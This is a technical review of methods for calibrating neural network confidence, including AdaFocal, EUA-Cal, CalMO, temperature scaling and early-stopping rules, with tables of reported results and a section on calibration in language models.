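Theory also suggests that γ affects held-out calibration. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull) proves that focal loss equals a strictly proper loss applied after a fixed transformation that raises confidence. The network's own outputs come before that transformation, so focal loss pushes them towards underconfidence on the training data. For common values of γ, the transformation resembles temperature scaling with T between 0.4 and 0.5. The underconfidence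 roughly cancels the usual overconfidence on new data, but how well it does so depends on the dataset, which is a reason to adjust γ by feedback.

### From CalFocal to AdaFocal

Ghosh and colleagues first tried a simpler method, CalFocal. For a training example with true-class confidence p, it sets

γ = exp(λ × (p − A))

where A is the accuracy in the validation bin whose range contains p, and λ controls the strength. If A is 0.8 and λ is 10, γ is 0.14 at p = 0.6, 1 at p = 0.8 and 4.5 at p = 0.95. Training therefore pushes the example towards a confidence of 0.8 and then largely lets go.

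CalFocal reduced ECE with λ = 10 and λ = 100, but FLSD-53, the focal loss with two fixed exponents, reduced it further. Setting λ = 100 also hurt accuracy. In the lowest bin, moving training confidence closer to validation accuracy also moved validation confidence closer to validation accuracy.

A second version replaces p with C, the mean validation confidence in the bin:

γ = exp(λ × (C − A))

It performed about as well or slightly better. It also targets the right quantity, since C can already match A while training confidence is still far away.

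Both versions set γ from the current difference alone, which causes two problems. First, if λ = 1 and the network stays overconfident by 0.05 in some bin, the second version keeps γ at 1.05 however long the overconfidence lasts. Second, if a high γ corrects the overconfidence, γ drops back to 1, which removes the restraint that was working.

AdaFocal solves both problems by multiplying the previous γ:

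new γ = old γ × exp(λ × (C − A))

With λ = 1 and a steady difference of 0.05, each update multiplies γ by 1.051.

| Updates with a difference of 0.05 | γ in CalFocal | γ in AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 1.05 | 20 (the cap) |

If the difference falls to zero after 20 updates, AdaFocal keeps γ at 2.7. If the network then becomes underconfident by 0.05, another 20 updates bring γ back to 1. The logarithm of γ is in effect the sum of all past differences.

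The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with 15 equal-width bins and set γ = 1 in each.
2. Train for one epoch. For each training example, find the bin that contains its true-class confidence and use that bin's γ in the loss.
3. Run the validation set through the network, sort its predictions into 15 new equal-mass bins, and compute C and A for each.
4. Update each bin's γ with the rule above, but never let it exceed 20.
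5. If γ falls below 0.2, switch that bin to inverse focal loss with an exponent of 0.2.
6. Repeat from step 2 until training ends.

Step 5 is necessary because multiplication cannot reduce a positive γ to zero. Even γ = 0 would only give cross-entropy, which left the ResNet-50 underconfident on ImageNet. Inverse focal loss raises confidence more strongly than cross-entropy does. In a bin that uses inverse focal loss, the exponent grows while the network is underconfident, up to a limit of 2, and shrinks while the network is overconfident. If the exponent falls below 0.2, the bin returns to focal loss.

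The cap of 20 keeps γ from growing so large that later updates can't reduce it in time. Without a cap, AdaFocal had a lower ECE than FLSD-53 in seven of nine runs and a similar or slightly higher one in the other two. The inverse exponent is limited to 2 because larger values made training unstable.

On CIFAR-10, γ settled near 1 in the high-confidence bins and near 20 in the low-confidence ones. At a confidence of 0.5, γ = 20 cuts the gradient to about 1/70,000 of its value under cross-entropy, by the formula for focal loss's slope in the previous section. A training example with this γ and confidence has almost no direct influence on the weights, and its confidence rises mainly when other examples change them. On ImageNet, every bin except the highest switched to inverse focal loss at some point.

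### Results and costs

The table compares AdaFocal with cross-entropy, using averages over five runs. All figures are percentages of the test set.

| Network and data | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, cross-entropy with temperature scaling | ECE, AdaFocal | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.24 | 2.11 | 0.66 | 4.95 | 5.30 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.17 | 3.71 | 1.36 | 23.30 | 22.60 |
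| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 7.81 | 3.73 | 2.61 | 42.90 | 45.49 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.93 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 27.08 | 27.07 |
| Convolutional network, 20 Newsgroups | 18.57 | 4.08 | 2.62 | 26.68 | 28.53 |
| BERT, 20 Newsgroups | 8.47 | 4.46 | 3.96 | 16.05 | 17.22 |

AdaFocal had the lowest ECE of six training methods in 14 of 15 combinations of network and dataset. The best temperature for its networks was always between 0.96 and 1.10, so temperature scaling had little left to correct.

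Cross-entropy with temperature scaling is the fairer comparison, because it uses the same validation labels as AdaFocal. AdaFocal without scaling still had a lower ECE in 14 of the 15 combinations, although the advantage was much smaller. Its test error was higher than cross-entropy's in nine of them, by 2.6 points for the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Ghosh and colleagues also varied the number of bins AdaFocal uses during training, with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 validation images.

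| Bins | Validation images per bin | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.63% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.53% |
| 15 | 333 | 0.56% |
| 20 | 250 | 0.40% |
| 30 | 167 | 0.84% |
| 50 | 100 | 1.10% |

All of these are below FLSD-53's 1.67%, and the differences between 5 and 20 bins are probably too small to matter. Chance variation in each bin's measured accuracy may explain the worse results with more bins. If a bin of 100 images has a true accuracy of 90%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points. AdaFocal uses the same validation images after every epoch, so this error doesn't average out, and the method may keep steering towards a slightly wrong accuracy.

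The extra computation is small. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of training took 79 seconds and the pass over the validation set just under 3, which added 16 minutes to a 7.7-hour run. Short runs need more frequent updates. BERT trained for only 10 epochs, and with one update per epoch, a steady difference of 0.05 would raise γ only to 1.65. Updating several times per epoch gave better calibration for BERT but increased the extra computation proportionally.

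### Why validation labels are essential

AdaFocal uses validation labels after every epoch, 350 times in the CIFAR runs. Training confidence only determines which γ applies to each training example. The results therefore show that feedback from labelled validation data can steer held-out confidence through the training loss, but not that training confidence alone is enough to do so.

The same rule would worsen calibration if we computed C and A on a fitted training set instead of labelled validation data. Accuracy would be 1 in every bin and confidence slightly lower, so the model would always appear underconfident. If confidence were 0.95, γ would fall below 0.2 after 33 updates, and inverse focal loss would then raise confidence further.

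The experiments also don't show how much AdaFocal gains from matching training examples to validation bins. A version that uses a single γ for all examples and adjusts it according to overall overconfidence would test this, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report one. Their closest result is the run with five bins, which did almost as well as the run with 15, so fine matching may not matter much.

AdaFocal tunes the network to the validation set, so anyone using it needs to measure ECE on a separate test set, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

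### Independent tests of AdaFocal

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's low ECE when they trained ResNet-50 networks with it, although they followed the original settings closely and corresponded with its authors. They suspect a small difference in the set-up, such as the exact weight decay. The table compares the two papers' ECE after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs in each, with the best temperature in brackets.

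| Data | Ghosh and colleagues: cross-entropy | Ghosh and colleagues: AdaFocal | Komisarenko and Kull: cross-entropy | Komisarenko and Kull: AdaFocal | Komisarenko and Kull: focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.11% (2.52) | 0.44% (1.06) | 1.03% (1.72) | 1.80% (1.63) | 1.48% (0.77) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.71% (2.16) | 1.36% (1.00) | 3.01% (1.45) | 2.96% (1.52) | 1.28% (0.91) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.73% (1.45) | 2.29% (0.96) | 5.57% (1.40) | 2.97% (1.10) | 2.21% (0.98) |

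The temperatures are more informative than the ECE values. In the second set of experiments, AdaFocal's CIFAR networks were still clearly overconfident. They needed temperatures of 1.63 and 1.52, about the same as with cross-entropy, although AdaFocal is supposed to produce networks that need no correction. Ordinary focal loss with γ = 3 did better than AdaFocal on all three datasets.

A second test gave mixed results. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) used the original code for each method they compared and chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy. In the long-tailed datasets below, some classes have far more training examples than others.

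| Network and data | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, AdaFocal | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5.95% | 16.04% | 73.9% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 21.70% | 29.00% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, long-tailed ImageNet | 16.11% | 34.01% | 41.8% | 31.2% |
| EfficientViT-M1, CIFAR-100 | 29.53% | 14.35% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

AdaFocal helped only the small vision transformer, EfficientViT-M1. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, because in the same experiments temperature scaling, which should normally lower ECE, raised it from 5.95% to 8.00% with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. *A smart fridge with AI-enabled food computing* (2025) gives weaker evidence from food recognition, where AdaFocal's update rule left a model at least as overconfident as ordinary focal loss did.

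Together, these tests suggest that the original figures are a best case. AdaFocal can work very well, but its success seems to depend on training details that nobody has yet identified.

### Holding on to early predictions

Xie and colleagues restrain confidence using an early checkpoint, saved before the network became overconfident. In their method, EUA-Cal, they first train with ordinary cross-entropy up to an epoch chosen on validation data (epoch 60 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR). They store a copy of the network at that point, then train with two penalties added to cross-entropy.

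One penalty grows as the current probabilities for a training example move away from the early network's probabilities. The other uses the early network's features, which are the values that enter its last layer. For each class, the method averages the features of the training examples, giving more weight to those with high true-class confidence. It then converts each example's similarity to these class averages into a second set of probabilities and penalises distance from those too.

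Both penalties are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This lets us calculate where training pushes an example that the network can fit separately. If α and β are the weights of the two penalties, the loss for that example is lowest at a true-class confidence of

(1 + α × early confidence + β × feature-based confidence) / (1 + α + β)

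where both confidences in the formula are for the correct class. With α = β = 0.2, an example for which both were 0.95 has a target of 0.986, while one for which both were 0.40 has a target of 0.829. Label smoothing, by contrast, gives every example the same target. EUA-Cal can therefore keep hard examples less confident than easy ones, which is the distinction that Wang and colleagues found label smoothing to erase.

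The table shows test ECE for a ResNet-50 with different parts of the method, averaged over three runs. The late checkpoint had higher validation accuracy than the early one but worse calibration.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.36% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Early predictions only | 0.75% | 3.30% | 2.50% |
| Early features only | 0.83% | 2.23% | 6.62% |
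| Both, from a late checkpoint | 2.14% | 6.24% | 3.63% |
| Both, from the early checkpoint | 0.54% | 1.28% | 1.38% |

The full method was slightly more accurate than cross-entropy on all three datasets, for example 77.7% against 76.8% on CIFAR-100. Using a late checkpoint also improved calibration, but much less than the full method did. This suggests that confidence on training examples carries useful information about their difficulty early in training, and that much of this information is lost later.

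The method also reduced the ECE of a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 from 9.56% to 0.89%, and that of Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge from 17.24% to 3.60%. It helped less when the test data differed from the training data. When Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on the easier ARC questions and tested on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the method reduced its ECE from 25.4% to 12.5%.

EUA-Cal needs validation labels to choose the early epoch, but not for continual feedback. On CIFAR, the published algorithm trains for 60 epochs and then runs the full 200, which makes training about 30% longer. The paper's baselines don't include AdaFocal or temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much EUA-Cal would improve on a simple correction after training.

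### Margins that survive small changes

Morosini and colleagues address a different problem, the fragile training margins described earlier, which collapse when an image changes slightly. Their method, CalMO, rewards margins that survive such changes.

The earlier bound on ECE, based on the average of e^(−m), also holds if m is the robust margin, the smallest margin within a given distance of the image. Suppose the margin on an image is 8. If small changes can reduce it by at most 2, the robust margin is at least 6 and e^(−m) is at most 0.0025. If they can reduce it by 9, the robust margin may be −1 and e^(−m) may be 2.7, which makes the bound useless.

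CalMO adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

- **Robustness:** The method searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible, then penalises the difference between the predictions on the original and changed images.
- **Smoothness:** The method penalises the squared slope of the margin with respect to the image's pixels.

The network can reduce the robustness penalty by becoming more confident on the changed image or less confident on the original, so the penalty doesn't rule out high confidence.

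Morosini and colleagues tested CalMO on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-20 and four optimizers from their earlier comparison. They fixed the penalty weights in advance at 0.5 for robustness and 0.01 for smoothness. The last two columns show test ECE divided by test error to adjust for differences in accuracy.

| Optimizer | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE divided by error, cross-entropy | ECE divided by error, CalMO |
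|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.056 | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.045 | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.019 | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| SAM | 0.020 | 0.017 | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The large improvement with Muon fits the theory, because only Muon's margins seemed fragile. Neither penalty achieved it alone. The smoothness penalty gave an ECE of 0.046 and the robustness penalty gave 0.052. With SGD and AdamW, much of the reduction in ECE came with fewer errors, and one penalty on its own gave a slightly lower ECE than both together. With SAM, the improvement of 0.003 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.005).

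The theory behind CalMO also doesn't guarantee that robust training margins will help on new images, though they may. Its bound on the training data covers only changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and the search takes three steps of 2/255, so it never goes beyond 6/255. Most new photographs differ from every training photograph by far more than that.

Each search step runs the network forward and backward, so a training step probably takes several times as much computation as usual. Morosini and colleagues point out that dropping the robustness penalty saves most of the extra computation, and that training longer with cross-entropy doesn't close the gap. They tested only small image networks, with accuracies well below the 95% that a ResNet-50 reaches on CIFAR-10.

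Of the three methods, CalMO comes closest to steering held-out confidence from training data alone, since its loss uses no validation labels and the experiments used them only to choose the best step. But it acts on the margins around each training image, which can't be inferred from training confidence. The choice of optimizer mattered about as much as the new loss. SAM with ordinary cross-entropy had almost the same ECE as Muon with CalMO, and higher accuracy.

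## Is it better to stop early or to correct confidence after training?

Someone who trains with ordinary cross-entropy can keep a checkpoint from before calibration worsened, or train to the end and then fit a temperature. Both options need labelled validation data. Mukhoti and colleagues report figures for both from the ResNet-50 run on CIFAR-10 described earlier.

| Choice | Test error | Test ECE |
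|---|---|---|
| Stop at the lowest validation ECE (epoch 151) | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Stop at the lowest validation loss (epoch 153) | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| Train to the end (epoch 350) | 4.95% | 4.35% |
| Train to the end, then divide the logits by 2.5 | 4.95% | 1.35% |

Stopping at the lowest validation ECE leads to 239 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images than training to the end. With temperature scaling, the fully trained network keeps its low error, and its ECE falls below that of the early checkpoint. Its test cross-entropy also halves, from 0.41 to 0.20. (With FLSD-53, there is less to recover. ECE was 0.85% at the best-calibrated epoch and 1.55% at the end.)

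The correction also lowers confidence in right answers. The share of test images with a confidence of at least 0.99 falls from 95.9% to 7.3%, and 99.7% of the predictions still in that group are correct. Some mistakes still have high confidence, such as the car labelled a truck, where confidence falls only from 0.9999 to 0.96.

### Two parts of the validation loss

Berta and colleagues explain why the lowest validation loss is a poor guide to the best checkpoint. They split the loss on new data into two parts:

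refinement error = lowest loss that any function g of the network's outputs can reach

calibration error = loss − refinement error

The function g can replace each set of class probabilities with any other set. The best replacement is the true class frequencies among all inputs that get the same output from the network. A perfect correction after training would therefore remove the calibration error and leave the refinement error.

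Suppose a two-class network always has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time, whichever class it predicts. Its loss is 0.470. Changing every confidence to 0.90 lowers the loss to 0.325, so the calibration error is 0.145 and the refinement error is the remaining 0.325. A second network is also right 90% of the time, but it has two levels of confidence and is right 99% of the time at the higher level and 81% at the lower. Its refinement error is lower, at 0.271. Refinement error therefore depends on how well a network separates easy examples from hard ones, as well as on its accuracy.

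When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, refinement error kept falling after calibration error had begun to rise. The following invented figures illustrate the consequence.

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Validation loss is lowest at epoch 60, although neither of its two components is lowest then. Perfectly correcting the model's confidence would reduce the loss to 0.20 at epoch 60, but to 0.18 at epoch 100.

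### Stopping at the lowest corrected loss

Berta and colleagues therefore propose a different stopping rule:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set.
2. Record the validation cross-entropy at that temperature.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest corrected loss, together with its temperature.

Searching over every possible g would badly overfit the validation set, whereas a temperature is a single number. Fitting it is fast because the loss is convex in 1/T, so a computer can find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval. In a simplified setting, with two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions of the same shape, the paper proves that one temperature removes all the calibration error of any linear classifier that does better than chance. For real networks, the corrected loss is only an estimate of refinement error.

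They trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide-ResNet ten times on each of three image datasets. The table shows average test cross-entropy after temperature scaling for three ways of choosing the epoch.

| Network and data | Lowest validation loss | Highest validation accuracy | Lowest corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
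| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| Wide-ResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Compared with stopping at the lowest validation loss, the new rule lowers the final loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, by 2 to 4% on CIFAR-10 and by 1% or less on SVHN. Only the CIFAR-100 gains are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy falls little, if at all. For the ResNet-18, it rose from 94.6% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 73.2% to 73.0% on CIFAR-100. Choosing the epoch by accuracy needs no fitting and did nearly as well as the new rule on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it did worse than stopping at the lowest validation loss.

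The tabular experiments covered 196 datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. The models were two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing the epoch and other settings by corrected loss helped in most cases. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to tell whether this helped. The benefit became visible at about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were used for validation. Stopping at the epoch with the highest accuracy often left a poor cross-entropy, even after correction.

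The paper's theory for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, suggests that the possible gain varies a lot, with a predicted reduction in loss of 2% in one typical example and up to 25% in the most favourable cases. The theory varies the strength of regularization instead of the epoch. Calibration error reaches its minimum before refinement error when most input features are about equally informative, and after it when only a few of many features are informative.

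### Rankings that reverse after correction

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, found that the better of two networks can become the worse one after correction. They trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10N label set in which 40% of the labels are wrong. The best temperature on held-out data rose during training, so the uncorrected loss increasingly penalized late checkpoints for overconfidence, much of which temperature scaling could remove.

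They also tested averaging a network's weights over all epochs so far and combining the predictions of several networks. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can change the predicted class, so it can reverse how networks rank by error. On the labels with 40% mistakes, the best single network had only about 10 filters in its first layers. After both kinds of averaging, the best number was about 50 for error and 25 for corrected loss. On satellite photographs of 62 types of land use, a constant learning rate gave the worst results before these steps and the best afterwards.

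The next table shows how much Ranjan and colleagues improved test cross-entropy by choosing the last epoch after correction instead of before it. The correction was weight averaging followed by temperature scaling.

| Data | No correction | Corrected, epoch chosen before | Corrected, epoch chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 0.435 | 0.269 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | 0.722 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
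| CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | 1.009 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 1.511 | 1.483 | 1.443 |
| Satellite photographs | 1.583 | 1.627 | 1.554 |

With the original labels, correcting confidence after training helps a great deal, and the choice of epoch makes no difference. With noisy labels, the choice of epoch also matters, and it more than doubles the improvement when 9% of the labels are wrong. On the satellite photographs, correcting a checkpoint chosen too early was worse than no correction. These figures don't show how much of the gain comes from temperature scaling alone, because weight averaging also reduces the influence of mislabelled examples.

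The same kind of reversal can mislead anyone comparing methods. Ashukha and colleagues combined several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and also averaged their predictions over altered copies of each image. This extra averaging made the cross-entropy worse without temperature scaling but better with it. They recommend comparing cross-entropy only at each method's best temperature.

### Why the training set can't supply the temperature

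Fitting the temperature T requires held-out data, which leaves less of that data for testing. Once every training margin is positive, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss, as shown earlier. Lowering T scales up the logits, so fitting T on the training set would push it toward 0 and make the network more confident when it should become less confident.

The table shows this for a two-class prediction with a margin of 4. The last column gives the loss if the network is equally confident but wrong (a margin of −4).

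| Temperature | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |
| 2.5 | 0.832 | 0.184 | 1.784 |

When a classifier gets every training example right, lowering the temperature T reduces the training loss, so the loss is lower at T = 0.5 than at 1, and lower still at 0.25. Validation data also contain mistakes, and the loss on those nearly doubles when T goes from 1 to 0.5. Using validation data, Mukhoti and colleagues chose a temperature of 2.5 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which is above 1 and so lowers confidence.

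A few training errors would give a finite temperature, but one that matches confidence to training accuracy, not to accuracy on new data.

Berta and colleagues face the same problem when a classifier gets every validation example right. They mix each corrected prediction with a uniform distribution over the classes, which gets a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of examples used for the fit. This avoids an infinite loss if a later prediction is wrong. It wouldn't fix a temperature fitted on 45,000 training images in ten classes, because the network could still have a confidence of 0.99998 in every prediction.

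### Can we do without a separate held-out set?

The simplest way to save held-out data is to use one validation set for several purposes. Berta and colleagues chose the epoch and fitted the temperature on the same validation examples. They compared this with five-fold cross-validation, which fits the temperature on four fifths of the validation set, measures the loss on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Using the same examples for both steps did about as well on tabular data, probably because the temperature is a single number and can't overfit much. Ashukha and colleagues' repeated splitting of the test set, described earlier, also removes the need for a separate validation set, but it still requires labels for data outside the training set.

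With cross-validation, an engineer could train five networks, each without a different fifth of the training set, so that every example gets a prediction from a network that never trained on it. A temperature fitted on those predictions could then correct the confidence of a sixth network trained on all the data. This takes five extra training runs, and the temperature might come out slightly too high, because networks trained on less data tend to be more overconfident. Berta and colleagues leave combining their stopping rule with cross-validation to future work.

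*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses empirical Bayes, a method that needs only training data. It averages the predictions of many possible sets of weights, giving more influence to those that are small and fit the training labels. It sets the strength of the preference for small weights to the value that makes the observed training labels most probable before any fitting. In the paper's mathematical model, a two-class network with random first-layer weights, this classifier is well calibrated even when it has more weights than training examples. But it makes more errors than the alternatives, and sampling many sets of weights takes a lot of computation for a large network.

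Changing the training data is another option. Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples, with the labels blended in the same proportions, so the network also learns intermediate probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, compared Mixup with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling on held-out data. Test cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 was 0.82 with Mixup and 2.01 with temperature scaling, and on SVHN it was 0.34 and 0.69.

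I doubt the advantage is this large. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training labels changed, the temperature-scaled networks had a loss of 3.21. A very high temperature would have given each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30. The procedure for fitting the temperature therefore probably stopped far from the best value.

### What a single temperature can't correct

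The theoretical part of Chidambaram and Ge's paper doesn't depend on that procedure. It concerns classes that overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either of two classes. Take a photograph that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and a ten-class network that has memorised a similar photograph with the label "cat". Suppose it produces a logit of 14.6 for cat and 0.4 for every other class. (These are the average largest and second-largest logits that they measured on CIFAR-10 training images.)

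A temperature of about 6.5 lowers the probability of "cat" to the correct 0.50, but it spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine classes, so "dog" and "truck" each get 0.056. The average loss on this photograph is then 1.79, the lowest any temperature can give, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that this can happen on a large scale. They assume that the network fits its training examples with wide margins and that its logits change little close to those examples. Under these assumptions, even the best temperature, chosen using the true probabilities, leaves an error that grows with the overlap. With many classes and substantial overlap, the corrected predictions are hardly better than giving every class the same probability. However, the proof concerns errors in all the class probabilities, not just the confidence. In the cat example,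 the corrected confidence is right, since the network gives "cat" 0.50 and is correct half the time. The result therefore matters most to someone who needs to know which other classes are plausible.

Temperature scaling also relies on new data resembling the validation data. If accuracy falls because the inputs have changed, the old temperature may no longer lower confidence enough. Temperature scaling also does little to help recognise unfamiliar images, because it divides the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images by the same number. When Mukhoti and colleagues used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images in the test described earlier, the AUROC of the ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy was 61.7% before temperature scaling and 59.7% after it. A temperature fitted to the original data can still bring confidence closer to accuracy on new data, as in the ImageNet tests by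 Garg and colleagues, but reliably correcting the remaining error requires labels from the new data.

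## Do language models show the same pattern?

A language model is also a classifier. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and developers train it with cross-entropy. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text, and most passages appear once or a few times. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, such as a thousand exam questions, often for several epochs.

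### Pretraining on text seen once

Each training step computes the model's probabilities before updating the weights, so the training loss on new text is measured on data the model hasn't trained on. Training and held-out confidence are therefore unlikely to diverge much. Similarly, Carrell and colleagues found that a network given new images in every epoch stayed well calibrated. A language model's training and held-out confidence can still diverge on passages that recur often enough for the model to memorise them.

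Language limits a model's confidence, as the blurry photographs did. Many sentences begin the same way but continue differently, so a model can't lower its loss by giving one continuation a probability of 1.

Berta and colleagues, citing earlier studies, write that single-pass pretraining on large datasets often gives good calibration and that fine-tuning tends to undo it. Researchers have measured calibration on held-out questions, but the small gap between training and validation confidence in pretraining is an inference from how the training works.

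### Three kinds of confidence

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a single next token. Answer probability is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, in any wording. Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's reply that expresses how likely the answer is to be correct, such as "I'm 90% sure".

A model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris" or "It's Paris". The first token of the second reply could have a probability of only 0.3 even if every likely reply names Paris, so a token's probability can understate the model's confidence in its answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single token, the letter. Researchers usually rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to 1. If A has a probability of 0.60, the other three letters total 0.20 and all remaining tokens total 0.20, the confidence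 in A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

### Base models are well calibrated on short answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated a language model's confidence on open-ended questions by sampling 50 replies to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. The confidence is the largest group's share of the replies, and the prediction is correct if that group has the right answer.

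They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and included base models, which have only been pretrained, and instruct models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or with chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning first.

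Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so even small models that made many mistakes had suitably low confidence. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Base models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on mathematics. Confidence was the share of replies that gave the most common answer, so if 30 of 50 replies agreed and the rest were spread across many other answers, confidence was 0.60. On easy problems, however, the most common answer was right close to 100% of the time.

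### Why pretraining favours calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues start from the loss. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its answer probability is 0.70. Lowering that probability to 0.60, and scaling up all other answers in proportion, reduces the average loss per question by

[−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3] − [−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4] = 0.696 − 0.673 = 0.023

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss on new data. The rest of the argument is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker statements, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn, and that these are easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. With chain-of-thought it usually can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet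 produced.

To test this, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted it most accurately were also the best calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast with image classifiers to when training stops. In their account, developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises, while people who train classifiers care about classification error and often continue as the held-out loss goes up. This explanation agrees with the image runs described earlier, in which test loss and ECE rose together, but Nakkiran and colleagues don't test it by training a language model until its held-out loss rises. Stopping at the lowest loss also gives only approximate calibration, as with the ResNet-50 that Mukhoti and colleagues trained.

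### Fine-tuning brings the classifier pattern back

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice science questions with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The training sets had 1,119 questions for ARC-Challenge, 2,251 for the easier ARC-Easy and 11,679 for SciQ. Confidence is the probability of the chosen letter, and the figures are averages over three training runs with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

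| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | ECE divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 81.31% | 17.24% | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | ARC-Easy | 92.81% | 6.54% | 0.91 |
| Llama3-8B | SciQ | 93.40% | 6.42% | 0.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 81.54% | 17.36% | 0.94 |
| Llama3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 92.76% | 6.75% | 0.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SciQ | 94.03% | 5.83% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | ARC-Challenge | 91.50% | 8.10% | 0.95 |
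| Qwen3-8B-Base | ARC-Easy | 97.31% | 2.41% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SciQ | 96.27% | 3.64% | 0.98 |

A ratio near 1 means almost full confidence in every answer. All nine ratios are at least 0.90, while the ResNet-50 that the same group trained on CIFAR-100 had a ratio of 0.40. Qwen3-8B-Base has a lower ECE than the Llama models because it makes fewer mistakes, and there is no sign that it is less confident in its wrong answers.

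If the models were overconfident at every level, their mean held-out confidence was between 98.6% and 99.9%, so the confidence gap was less than 1.5 points in all nine cases.

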